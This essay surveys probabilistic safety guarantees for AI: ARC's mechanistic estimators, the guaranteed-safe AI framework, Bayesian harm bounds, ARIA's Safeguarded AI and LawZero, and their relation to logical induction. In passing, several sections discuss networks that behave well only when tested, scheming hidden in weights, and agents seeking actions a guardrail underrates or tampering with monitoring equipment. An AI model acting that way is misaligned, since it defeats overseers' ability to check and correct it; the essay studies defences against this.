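ARC calls such estimators "mechanistic", a term it has not defined formally. The main idea is never to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, a rough initial argument gives an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would give 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred observed outputs as 1 and keeps the initial estimate of 0 for the rest. This is a sensible precaution against a network that behaves well only when it detects a test, though it looks unreasonable for an ordinary one.

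Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds once in a million times. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is one in 10¹⁸. Measuring the three rates separately takes about three million runs, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

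The first substantial result came in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). It covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a fixed function to each sum. The weights are random, as they are before training. The method estimates the network's expected output without running it on any input. It summarises the possible values in one layer by their means, covariances and, optionally, correlations among three or four values at a time. It then uses these to calculate the same summary for the next layer, and so on to the output.

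They proved that for networks of a fixed depth, if the answer must be sufficiently precise, this is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, they did 10 to 100 times better. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The programs also often took longer to run, because the researchers had not optimised them for real hardware.

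The method's advantage over sampling was greatest for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. With that much computation, sampling estimates such small probabilities less accurately than always guessing zero.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares its result for untrained networks, which do nothing useful, to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to keep the estimate accurate through each step of training. Training can make particular correlations among many values important, but the current method discards most of them. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which correlations to track, updated as the weights change. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate a random one by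 using their estimates in place of samples, though this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

### When an estimate is confidently wrong

The main objection is that an estimate without a proof can be wrong even when it is made with high confidence. Even a very low estimate of the chance of catastrophe is not a harm bound, because the true chance could be higher.

Fermat's last theorem shows how presuming independence can mislead. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is above 2. Christiano and colleagues count how many numbers have the form aⁿ + bⁿ and how many have the form cⁿ, then presume that the two properties are independent. For cubes, this predicts that a solution exists with probability 1, and that there should be about three among numbers below a million. There are none. The estimate gives that outcome a probability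 of about 5%, so it could be bad luck. But a formula turns any solution for cubes into a larger one, so solutions of different sizes are not independent. Closer study shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones to start from, so the probability drops from 1 to 0.

A network that deceives its testers could mislead an estimator in the same way. If its harmful behaviour depends on parts that work together, an estimator that assumes those parts are independent will underestimate the probability of that behaviour.

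ARC accepts that a heuristic argument can be wrong. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that whenever one fails, a better argument exists that explains the failure, and the estimator can take that argument into account. The formula for cubes is an example. This reply relies on the no-coincidence principle, which is still a conjecture. Even if the principle is true, it guarantees only that the better argument exists, whereas a developer needs to have that argument before deploying the network.

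ARC's answer to the second difficulty is to build the explanation during training, recording each new structure as it forms. Studying only the finished network might not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code except its output for each input. A network's weights could in principle hide a dangerous mechanism just as thoroughly. *Competing with sampling* conjectures that finding the explanation can take at most a constant factor longer than training, and considers even doubling the cost well worth it to avoid catastrophe.

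One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical post, is that an explanation of limited size must omit most of a network's details. It would have to include any scheming, even scheming that contributes nothing to the network's performance, while omitting the many other details that also contribute nothing. Nobody has shown how to make that selection reliably.

The results so far do not answer this objection. The 2026 method succeeded on networks with random weights, where presuming independence was safest because the weights have no hidden purpose. For networks with structure that an estimator must be told about, the Alignment Research Center concedes that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

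## What a probabilistic bound means in guaranteed-safe AI

A heuristic estimate of risk can be too low without anyone noticing. A harm bound is a stronger claim because it is a proven upper limit, within a stated model of the world, on the probability of violating a safety specification. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that developers of highly capable AI should have to supply such figures, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They gave the name "guaranteed-safe AI" to a family of approaches that several of them had been developing separately.

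Testing provides only weak evidence that an AI system is safe. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing can still support a rough estimate. For example, a self-driving car that covers a million miles without human help probably fails less than once per million miles. Even that estimate is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. The estimate also holds only if driving conditions stay as they were during the test, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A system that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any number of tests and still be unsafe.

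### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed-safe system has three parts besides the AI. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes how far the AI meets the specification according to the world model. One proposed use is screening orders for synthetic DNA, where the world model would relate molecular structures to disease and the specification would set a conservative limit on the risk that a sequence could help someone make a pathogen.

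Nobody has to understand how the AI works, because the verifier can check its outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that the world is often easier to model than the AI is, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

In the formal version, a policy π is a rule that maps the AI's past observations and actions to its next action. The specification assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each policy π and world model m. For an AI that runs a dam, ψ(π, m) could be the probability that the reservoir overflows in model m under policy π. The verifier calculates or estimates this number, and the system qualifies if it falls within a permitted range. Ideally, society would choose that range by collective deliberation.

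### Proofs, sound bounds and converging estimates

The definition allows guarantees of different strengths:

- A proof that the system always meets the specification in the world model, whatever inputs it receives.
- A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. If the bound is one in 1,000, the probability in the world model is one in 1,000 or less.
- An estimate of an upper bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing time.

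Suppose the world model implies a 3 in 10,000 chance that the reservoir overflows this year. Nobody can then prove that it never overflows. "At most one in 1,000" is a sound bound, though a loose one. A converging estimate might be one in a million today and reach 3 in 10,000 only after another month of computing, and today's figure would give no sign of the error. (Logical induction's guarantees, which hold only in the limit, have the same weakness.)

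Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. A search that would cover every possible input if it ran forever is level 6. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the search has covered after a finite time. Level 9 is a sound bound, with proof as the case where the bound is zero, and level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read. They count only levels 8 to 10 as strong guarantees. An estimate that merely converges can therefore satisfy their definition of guaranteed-safe AI without counting as a strong guarantee.

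### Where the probability comes from

The most familiar source of probability in a harm bound is ignorance of the world. Nobody knows how much rain will fall above the dam, and experts may disagree about how fast it reaches the reservoir. A world model can assign a probability to each amount of rain and to each competing theory of runoff.

Uncertainty about the specification can produce a probability of violation even when the outcome is certain. If opening a gate is certain to flood an empty field, and the system assigns a 5% probability to an interpretation of "harm" that includes flooded fields, the probability of a violation is 5%. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a distribution over specifications partly because people disagree about borderline cases of harm. They also sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative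 would have led to a better outcome, though someone still has to choose the default.

Limited computation is another source of uncertainty. The world model and the specification together determine the probability of a violation, so any doubt about that number is logical uncertainty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes a system in which the ideal answer to a question is the probability that Bayes' theorem gives from a fixed prior and fixed data. The claim "the ideal probability of harm is below 0.05" is therefore either true or false, and a system gives it a probability of 0.9 only because it has not done enough computation. If the system estimates the ideal probability at 0.02 and its error is at most 0.01, the claim is true. But the paper leaves measuring this error to future work.

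Sometimes there is no good reason to choose any particular probability. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. The formal definition allows for it by letting a world model give a set of probability distributions for what happens next. The verifier must show that the system is acceptable under every distribution in the set.

Suppose another company runs a dam upstream. The chance of an overflow is one in 10,000 if that company releases water without warning, and one in a million if it does not. Someone who puts the probability of such a release at 1% calculates an overall risk of about one in 500,000. If nobody can justify the 1%, the model can include every probability of a release from 0 to 1, and the bound rises to one in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, since a model that predicted people accurately would probably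 be too complex for anyone to understand. A simpler model can list a wide range of things a person might do, and the verifier can check that the system is safe in every case. However, a bound that covers the worst case may be too high to be useful.

### When two safeguards fail together

Very small bounds often come from multiplying probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant components, such as a camera and a laser scanner that both look for obstacles in front of a car. If each fails at most once in n uses and the failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. With n = 1,000, that is at most once in a million uses.

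Unless we assume independence, the failure rates support a bound of only one in 1,000, because the two sensors might always fail together. Suppose thick fog blinds both sensors on one use in 10,000. Each sensor can still have an overall failure rate of one in 1,000, so testing them separately would not expose the problem. But the car now loses both on at least one use in 10,000, a hundred times the rate of one in a million that multiplication gives. A heuristic estimator may presume independence until someone points out the fog. A sound bound of one in a million needs independence to be part of the world model, where others can challenge it.

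### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a verifier that does not know which world model, or theory, is right. The verifier starts with a prior probability for each theory on a list. As data arrive, it updates these to posterior probabilities by multiplying each theory's prior by the probability the theory gave to the data, then rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. The aim is to bound the probability of harm under the true theory.

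They compare the problem to a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority may outweigh the one member who correctly foresees harm. Adopting the most pessimistic estimate avoids this, but then one far-fetched theory can block every action. The verifier needs to consider pessimistic theories only if they are plausible enough.

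Suppose three theories about opening a gate remain:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1% | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 2% | 0.006 |
| C | 0.1 | 50% | 0.05 |

The average estimate is the sum of the products, or 6.2%. If C is right, the true risk is 50%, so the average is not a bound on it.

For their simpler result, Bengio and colleagues assume that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The verifier finds the theory with the largest product, here C, and uses that theory's probability of harm, 50%. They prove that after enough data, this figure is at least as high as the true probability of harm. The true theory eventually has the highest posterior. Any other theory the verifier chooses has a lower posterior but at least as large a product, so its probability of harm must be at least as high as the true theory's.

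The theorem assumes that the list contains the true theory, that this theory has a prior above zero, and that no two theories on the list are identical. It guarantees that the bound holds once there is enough data, but does not specify how much is enough. A developer therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether the bound already holds.

### When the data are not independent

An AI's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The true theory's posterior may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its prior. Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the reciprocal of this posterior never rises on average, whatever has happened so far. They compare the reciprocal to a share price that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could expect to profit by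 buying the share and waiting. The true theory's posterior therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its prior. The reciprocal is closely related to the martingale that Steinhardt proposed for keeping an AI's risk under control.

The verifier uses this to decide which theories to keep. It chooses a small number α, ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior, and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives. In the example, α = 0.2 removes C, whose posterior of 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1, and gives a bound of 2%. With α = 0.05, C stays and the bound is 50%.

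For the bound to hold at all times with probability at least 95%, α must be less than 0.05 times the true theory's prior. Unlike the simpler result, this one applies from the start. But a developer who doesn't know which theory is true can't know its prior, and so has to assume a minimum. If the prior halves for each extra bit needed to write a theory down, a true theory 1,000 bits long has a prior of around 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. An α below that would keep so many strange theories that the verifier might never allow anything.

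The result involves two probabilities. The 95% is the chance that the true world produces data for which the bounds are correct. If they are correct, each bound is an upper limit on the risk of one action, and these risks add up over many actions.

The verifier also has to learn from data what harm is. One theory may predict harm itself, while another predicts only whether the monitoring equipment records harm. While the equipment works, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the verifier keeps both. If the theory about harm predicts that tampering with the equipment is harmful, the verifier can block the first attempt to tamper.

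### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these bounds in a simulated game. An agent chooses among a machine's ten levers up to 25 times, and each lever gives a random reward around its own average. The averages depend on a hidden string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The levers with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous.

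A guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion exceeded a set limit. The experiment compared guardrails based on the two bounds with one that averaged over all the theories and with one that used the true theory. Each setting ran for 10,000 games.

Even the guardrail with access to the truth let many games end in explosions when the risk limit was 10% per choice. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of causing an explosion. With low enough limits, this guardrail almost eliminated explosions.

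The behavior of the guardrail for dependent data depended heavily on α. It rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent, while near 0 it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it did about as well as simple averaging, with sometimes more and sometimes fewer explosions. The guardrail based on the simpler bound was also very cautious, although its assumption of independent data was false here.

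In this game, the theorem gives a useful guarantee only at very cautious settings of α. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires an α below about 0.00005, and above roughly 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem guaranteed. With a large α, however, this high success rate came from the less dangerous levers, and the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of levers that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

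Bengio and colleagues list further obstacles to practical use. The calculations require searching an enormous number of theories, and a neural network would have to approximate that search. An agent might then learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

### Can anyone build a good enough world model?

Critics object that the world may be too complex and chaotic to model accurately enough for a meaningful guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that the AI is safe for n steps according to the model. The AI is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, that is 99.9% for a thousand steps but only 37% for a million. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, monitoring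 it for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trusted backup if any appear.

Justifying ε is difficult because a model's accuracy on ordinary actions may not carry over to the actions an AI chooses. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that errors can build up over a long prediction and that a planner tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. They conclude that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. In their example, a robot's model loses track of an obstacle hidden from view and predicts a clear path, which the planner takes.

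Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so such models must be possible. This is a good reply to the claim that no such model can exist. But the AI's model might be a neural network that nobody can read, and the framework needs one that people can trust. The argument also does not cover accidents, which an AI can cause without an accurate model.

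Their most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Regulators can then dispute a particular assumption, such as the independence of two sensors. This is an advantage over testing, but a model with explicit assumptions can still be wrong. The framework is most convincing where engineers already have good models, as with aircraft controllers, and least convincing for an AI that deals freely with people and markets.

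### Safeguarded AI turns to software

The largest attempt to put the framework into practice, Safeguarded AI, has changed direction. David Dalrymple led the programme from its launch at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an energy grid, under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

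In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI systems for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities. Ammann adds in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled work went to tools for modelling and proof.

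According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has a total budget of £59 million. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027. It still plans to work on physical systems as its tools improve, but its immediate goal is to make society more resilient to AI, not to put a harm bound on the most powerful models.

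### LawZero's bound on training

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*), is pursuing a different kind of bound. It wants to build a "Scientist AI" that predicts what will happen without having goals of its own. Other AI systems could then use its predictions as a guardrail. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero published in July 2026, is about the danger that training accidentally produces a predictor that hides risks.

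The paper proves an inequality of this form:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R measures how common dangerous predictors are before training. Randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C limits how much training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10 million.

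The safety case depends on both R and C being small, which the paper does not prove. It argues that R should be small because causing serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. These reasons are plausible, but experiments would have to test them before anyone could reliably estimate the risk.

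The bound also covers less than the one Bengio and colleagues sought in 2024. The earlier bound concerned harm under the true theory, whereas this one measures danger by the ideal probabilities that follow from the prior and the training data. If the data do not reveal a hazard, even a perfect predictor can miss it. The bound also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger systems built around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee", and describes extensions to AI agents as current research.

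### What cheap proof changes

In 2024, the difficulty of proof was a strong reason to settle for something weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues noted that proving even simple properties of software took highly specialised work, and suggested training AI to do most of it. People would not have to understand the resulting proofs, because a program of a few hundred lines could check them.

For ordinary software, the case for accepting a probabilistic bound weakens as proofs become easier to produce. An earlier American military research programme showed that formally verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, could withstand sustained attacks on real machines, among them a helicopter with people on board. But the effort needed for a proof had grown steeply with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to change this. In a call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA (2026)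 promises "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification". Dalrymple adds that a proof-checker is harder for an AI to fool than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case.

Neural networks that control physical systems are harder to verify. Ammann thinks it may be infeasible to prove directly that such a network keeps a power grid stable. She proposes that AI search instead for a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property. An example is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its resting state. If a checker confirms that this quantity always falls, the system must settle into that state. Some of the specifications she wants to verify are still harm bounds, such as a limit on how likely a system is to cause harm compared with doing nothing.

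A harm bound is a theorem about a world model, so harm bounds become easier to establish when proofs become easier to find. Easier proof reduces the doubt that comes from the verifier's limited computation, and may provide a sound bound where there was only a convergent estimate. But it does not help establish how often fog disables both of a car's sensors, or whether a specification covers everything people would consider harmful. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as verification improves, and ARIA is funding tools for examining them.

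## Did the turn to probability anticipate guaranteed-safe AI?

Work on logical uncertainty in agent foundations could have anticipated guaranteed-safe AI by influencing it, or by making the same kind of move earlier without influencing it. The published record contains almost no sign of influence. The two programmes do have a limited resemblance, since both use a probability where they cannot get a proof. But the probabilities mostly concern different things and come with different guarantees.

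### Evidence of influence

The 2024 framework paper cites no work on logical induction or logical uncertainty, although Dalrymple and colleagues evidently knew the people who worked on these topics. They cite Garrabrant for a paper on Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure) and one on how training can give an AI unintended goals. They cite Christiano as co-author of a list of safety problems and of a paper on training language models with human feedback. They cite Yudkowsky for an early warning about AI and for a paper with Soares, Fallenstein and Armstrong on AI that lets people correct it. They cite I. J. Good, who recognised the problem of logical uncertainty in 1950, only for a 1959 article, in a list of experts who warned about AI.

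The acknowledgements describe a different origin. At the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, Bengio, Dalrymple, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark discovered how similar their plans were, and they call this "a key causal factor in this paper's creation". Dalrymple also thanks Eric Drexler, whose "open agency model" of February 2023 divided a safe AI system into parts that specify a task, solve it and check the solution.

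The technical ideas come from older work in engineering and computer science. A fault tree, a standard tool of safety engineering, breaks an accident down into the combinations of component failures that could cause it, so that engineers can calculate the probability of the accident from the probabilities of the failures. In 1994 Hansson and Jonsson published a logic for requirements such as "the reservoir overflows within a day with probability at most 0.001", which software can check against a mathematical model. Researchers in computational learning theory prove that an algorithm will reach a given accuracy, with a given probability, after a given number of examples. These methods all predate logical induction and yield numbers that hold at a known point. Dalrymple and colleagues trace their three-part design to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon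 described in 1961.

The 2024 paper on bounding harm when the true theory is unknown has a similar background. Bengio and colleagues rely on Joseph Doob's 1949 theorem about Bayesian learning, a 1939 inequality by Jean Ville, and recent work by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter on cautious agents and learning by imitation. They cite nothing on logical induction. Hutter co-authored the 2012 paper on probabilities for sentences, but Bengio and colleagues use his later work.

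Logical induction and guaranteed-safe AI probably resemble each other partly because both draw on Ray Solomonoff's work. In the 1960s he proposed predicting observations by considering every computable hypothesis, giving more weight to simple ones and to those that predicted well. Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as combining this approach with Gaifman's work on assigning probabilities to logical sentences. Hutter built his theory of ideal agents on Solomonoff's method. Bengio and colleagues' verifier also keeps a list of theories and reweights them as evidence arrives.

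Both lines of work also argue from the impossibility of making money. But Bengio and colleagues' argument concerns a share that nobody can expect to profit from, which is closer to Steinhardt's martingale than to logical induction. Steinhardt was arguing against the view that safety over many steps required logic.

Informal influence is still possible, since the two communities overlap. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework paper, listed her affiliation as PIBBSS, an organisation whose fellowship has since supported research in the agent foundations tradition. But each main ingredient of guaranteed-safe AI has another documented source, which the people involved have credited.

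### Was it the same move?

Influence aside, the two programmes might still have followed the same path. The case for this rests on three premises:

- Both programmes started from proof.
- Both moved away from proof for the same reason.
- Both put a guaranteed probability in its place.

Agent foundations started with an agent that acts only on proofs, and some of the people behind guaranteed-safe AI also started with proofs. In 2023 Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed building safe systems up from sensors, memory and processors that come with proofs based on the laws of physics. Their examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area.

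Other branches of guaranteed-safe AI used probabilities from the beginning. Bengio's proposal was Bayesian, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite the falling failure rate of bridges as their model of success. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade, without anyone proving that a bridge could not fall.

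Agent foundations and guaranteed-safe AI use probability for reasons that only partly overlap. Löb's theorem prevented MIRI's idealised agent from trusting a successor as strong as itself, and a reasoner with limited time also needs beliefs about statements it has not yet proved. Löb's theorem plays no part in the case for guaranteed-safe AI, because people run the verifier from outside and can trust its proof system. The obstacle could return if an AI had to decide for itself whether to replace the verifier with a more powerful one, but that task is not part of the framework.

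Dalrymple and colleagues accept something weaker than proof mainly when nobody can find a proof or formally define the unwanted behaviour. Logical induction addresses only the first of these problems. Their framework also uses probability because parts break and weather varies, which has nothing to do with the limits of proof. They still place proof at the top of their scale, and a sound harm bound is itself a theorem.

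What replaced proof differs most of all, as a comparison of a logical inductor's price with a harm bound shows.

| | Price in a logical inductor | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | An idealised reasoner, which may be reasoning about itself | Developers and regulators, judging an AI from outside |
| Subject | Whether a mathematical statement is true | Whether an AI will violate a specification in a world model |
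| Kind of number | A best estimate, possibly too high or too low | An upper limit |
| When it holds | In the limit | Ideally from a stated time |
| What the theorem covers | The whole sequence of prices, which no fast trader can exploit | The number itself |

The contrast over time is not absolute, since the simpler bound of Bengio and colleagues also holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

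The difference between an estimate and an upper limit matters more. Suppose a calibrated reasoner examines 1,000 programs and gives each a probability of 0.001 of being faulty. We should expect about one to be faulty, even though the reasoner has made no mistake, and the estimate does not protect whoever installs that one. Calibration does not give a regulator an upper limit on the risk of each installation.

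### A controller and a valve

Suppose a pump keeps an underground station dry, and the station floods only if the pump's controller gives a wrong command or its outlet valve sticks. The engineers have the controller's complete code and a list of every reading that its sensors can produce, but checking the controller's response to all of them would cost too much. They give a probability of 0.001 to the claim that it gives a wrong command for at least one reading. From records of similar valves, they put the chance that this one sticks during the year at 0.0001. Then

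P(flood) ≤ P(wrong command) + P(valve sticks) = 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011.

This rule, known as the union bound, holds whether or not the two faults are independent. If they can happen together, adding the probabilities counts that case twice, so the sum can be too high but not too low.

Only the 0.001 expresses logical uncertainty, because the code and the list of readings already determine whether the controller ever gives a wrong command. Logical induction is meant for claims of this kind, and MIRI gave "this computer program has a bug in it" as an example when it announced the result. With enough computation, the 0.001 would become 0 or 1. If it became 0, the bound on flooding would fall to 0.0001. Further analysis of the code could not lower the bound any more, because the remaining risk depends on a metal part that someone would have to inspect.

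Strictly speaking, 0.0011 is not a harm bound. A world model that includes the controller's code determines every command the controller will give. If there is a fault and this year's readings are certain to trigger it, the probability of a flood in that model is close to 1, and 0.0011 is far too low. The figure correctly combines the engineers' beliefs, but a sound verifier could not accept the 0.001, because no proof supports it.

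A verifier could get a defensible bound on the controller's error rate by running it on readings drawn at random, in the proportions that the world model predicts. Random sampling turns a question about a fixed program into one that ordinary statistics can handle. About 3,000 runs without a wrong command would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one reading in 1,000 produces one. This is weaker than showing that the controller has no faults, because it could still issue wrong commands over a year of many readings. But the engineers know before they start how many runs they need.

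Logical induction offers no such deadline. Its criterion applies to the whole infinite sequence of prices, so anyone could replace the first million days' prices with arbitrary numbers and still have a logical inductor. If the engineers need an answer by day one million, the criterion allows any price for "the controller is faulty" on that day.

Even for a particular algorithm, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can give, for every sentence and every margin, a deadline after which the price of the sentence, if it is provable, always stays within that margin of $1. If such a program existed, a computer could find out whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof and for a missed deadline at the same time. A provable sentence never misses a deadline, so the computer would find the proof. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so it would eventually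 miss a deadline for some small margin. The search would therefore always end with the right answer. But logicians have shown that no program can always decide what a theory such as PA proves, so a program that gives these deadlines cannot exist.

The pump is an easier case, because the controller has a finite list of readings and a complete check would settle the matter. Once the deductive process publishes the result, a trader can buy underpriced shares without risk, and the limit on each trader's wealth in the original algorithm restricts how long the price can stay wrong. One could in principle use that limit to calculate a deadline for the price to be corrected. But the deadline would fall after the complete check, which the engineers could not carry out and which would make the market unnecessary.

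MIRI's earlier thinking fits the pump example better than logical induction does. In 2013, Fallenstein combined proof for the program with probability for the hardware. This approach would give the station a proof for the controller and a failure rate for the valve, and a guaranteed-safe system would ideally work the same way. If agent foundations researchers anticipated guaranteed-safe AI at all, they did so while they were still working on proof.

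### The closest points of contact

The loosest guarantee the framework allows, a converging estimate, is the one most like logical induction. The formal definition lets a verifier run forever, producing better and better estimates, so a verifier built from a logical inductor might well qualify. If PA proves that the world model gives a flood a probability below 0.001, the inductor's price for that statement will approach $1.

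However, a plain search for proofs would also converge, since it would eventually find the proof. Logical induction adds better guesses in the meantime, but those guesses have no guarantee on any particular day. A more useful verifier would give ranges that always contain the true probability and become narrower, such as 0 to 0.5 today and 0 to 0.01 next month. Anyone who stopped it early would still have a valid upper limit. Market prices can rise or fall, and today's price is not an upper limit on the true probability.

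On the other side, the best evidence that the inventors of logical inductors had something similar in mind is their stated interest in helping AI scientists "attain novel statistical guarantees" where reliability is hard to guarantee. They were thinking of systems that reason about programs, or about their own beliefs and effects on the world. They hoped that designers could relate practical methods to an ideal method that provably behaves well, as designers already relate some ways of training neural networks to Bayesian inference. But they did not propose to attach a number to each system, and they wrote that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use".

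In its announcement, MIRI suggested a use in a different part of the problem, learning what people want. Suppose an AI infers a player's goals from a game of chess, and the player makes a losing move by mistake. If the AI assumes that people always see the consequences of their moves, it may conclude that the player wanted to lose. It would avoid this error if it modeled the player as someone who knows the rules but has not worked out all their consequences.

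Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in learning a safety specification from human behaviour. They warn that such methods are often very sensitive to their assumptions about how people act, and that even unlimited data may fit several different goals. A better model of human mistakes could reduce the sensitivity, though not necessarily the ambiguity. If logical uncertainty supplied that model, it would contribute to the specification rather than the bound.

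It also arises in computing the bound, because the neural network Bengio and colleagues plan to use would only approximate the exact probabilities. Suppose the exact calculation gives a 2% risk for some action and the network gives 0.5%. If the limit is 1%, the guardrail allows an action it should block.

To correct for this, the developers would need to know, when the guardrail makes its decision, the maximum amount by which the network's answer could fall below the exact figure. Given enough experience of similar cases, a logical inductor might predict the size of such errors well on average, but it would not provide that maximum. An agent that searches for actions whose risks are underestimated makes the problem worse, because the cases it finds may be unlike the ones on which the predictions did well.

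### Infra-Bayesianism as a possible link

The best candidate for a connection is the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who studied these questions at MIRI. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) adapts the betting method of logical induction to predict observations instead of the truth of sentences. The forecaster does not need a complete theory of its surroundings, because it uses "incomplete models", each of which describes some features of the world and leaves the rest open. In the simplest example, the world produces an endless string of 0s and 1s in which every second digit repeats the one before. The other digits may follow any pattern, or an opponent may choose them after seeing the forecasts. Similarly, an incomplete model of the station could describe how the pump responds to a given water level and leave the weather open.

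Formally, an incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. For example, if each observation is 0, 1 or 2, a model might require only that each value has a probability of at least 0.1. This model would fit any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time.

Kosoy proves that, for any countable list of such models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge to every model on the list that is true of the world. The proof assigns each model a group of gamblers who make money if the model is true and the forecasts disagree with it. As in logical induction, a fixed-point theorem shows that there are predictions that keep every gambler's winnings bounded, so the forecasts must come to agree with every true model on the list.

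Kosoy later developed these ideas into infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and an agent judges an action by its worst expected result across the set. Guaranteed-safe AI handles Knightian uncertainty in much the same way, by requiring a system to be acceptable under every distribution in a set. Dalrymple and colleagues also cite a 2021 post by Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism, so a chain of published work connects logical induction to their framework paper.

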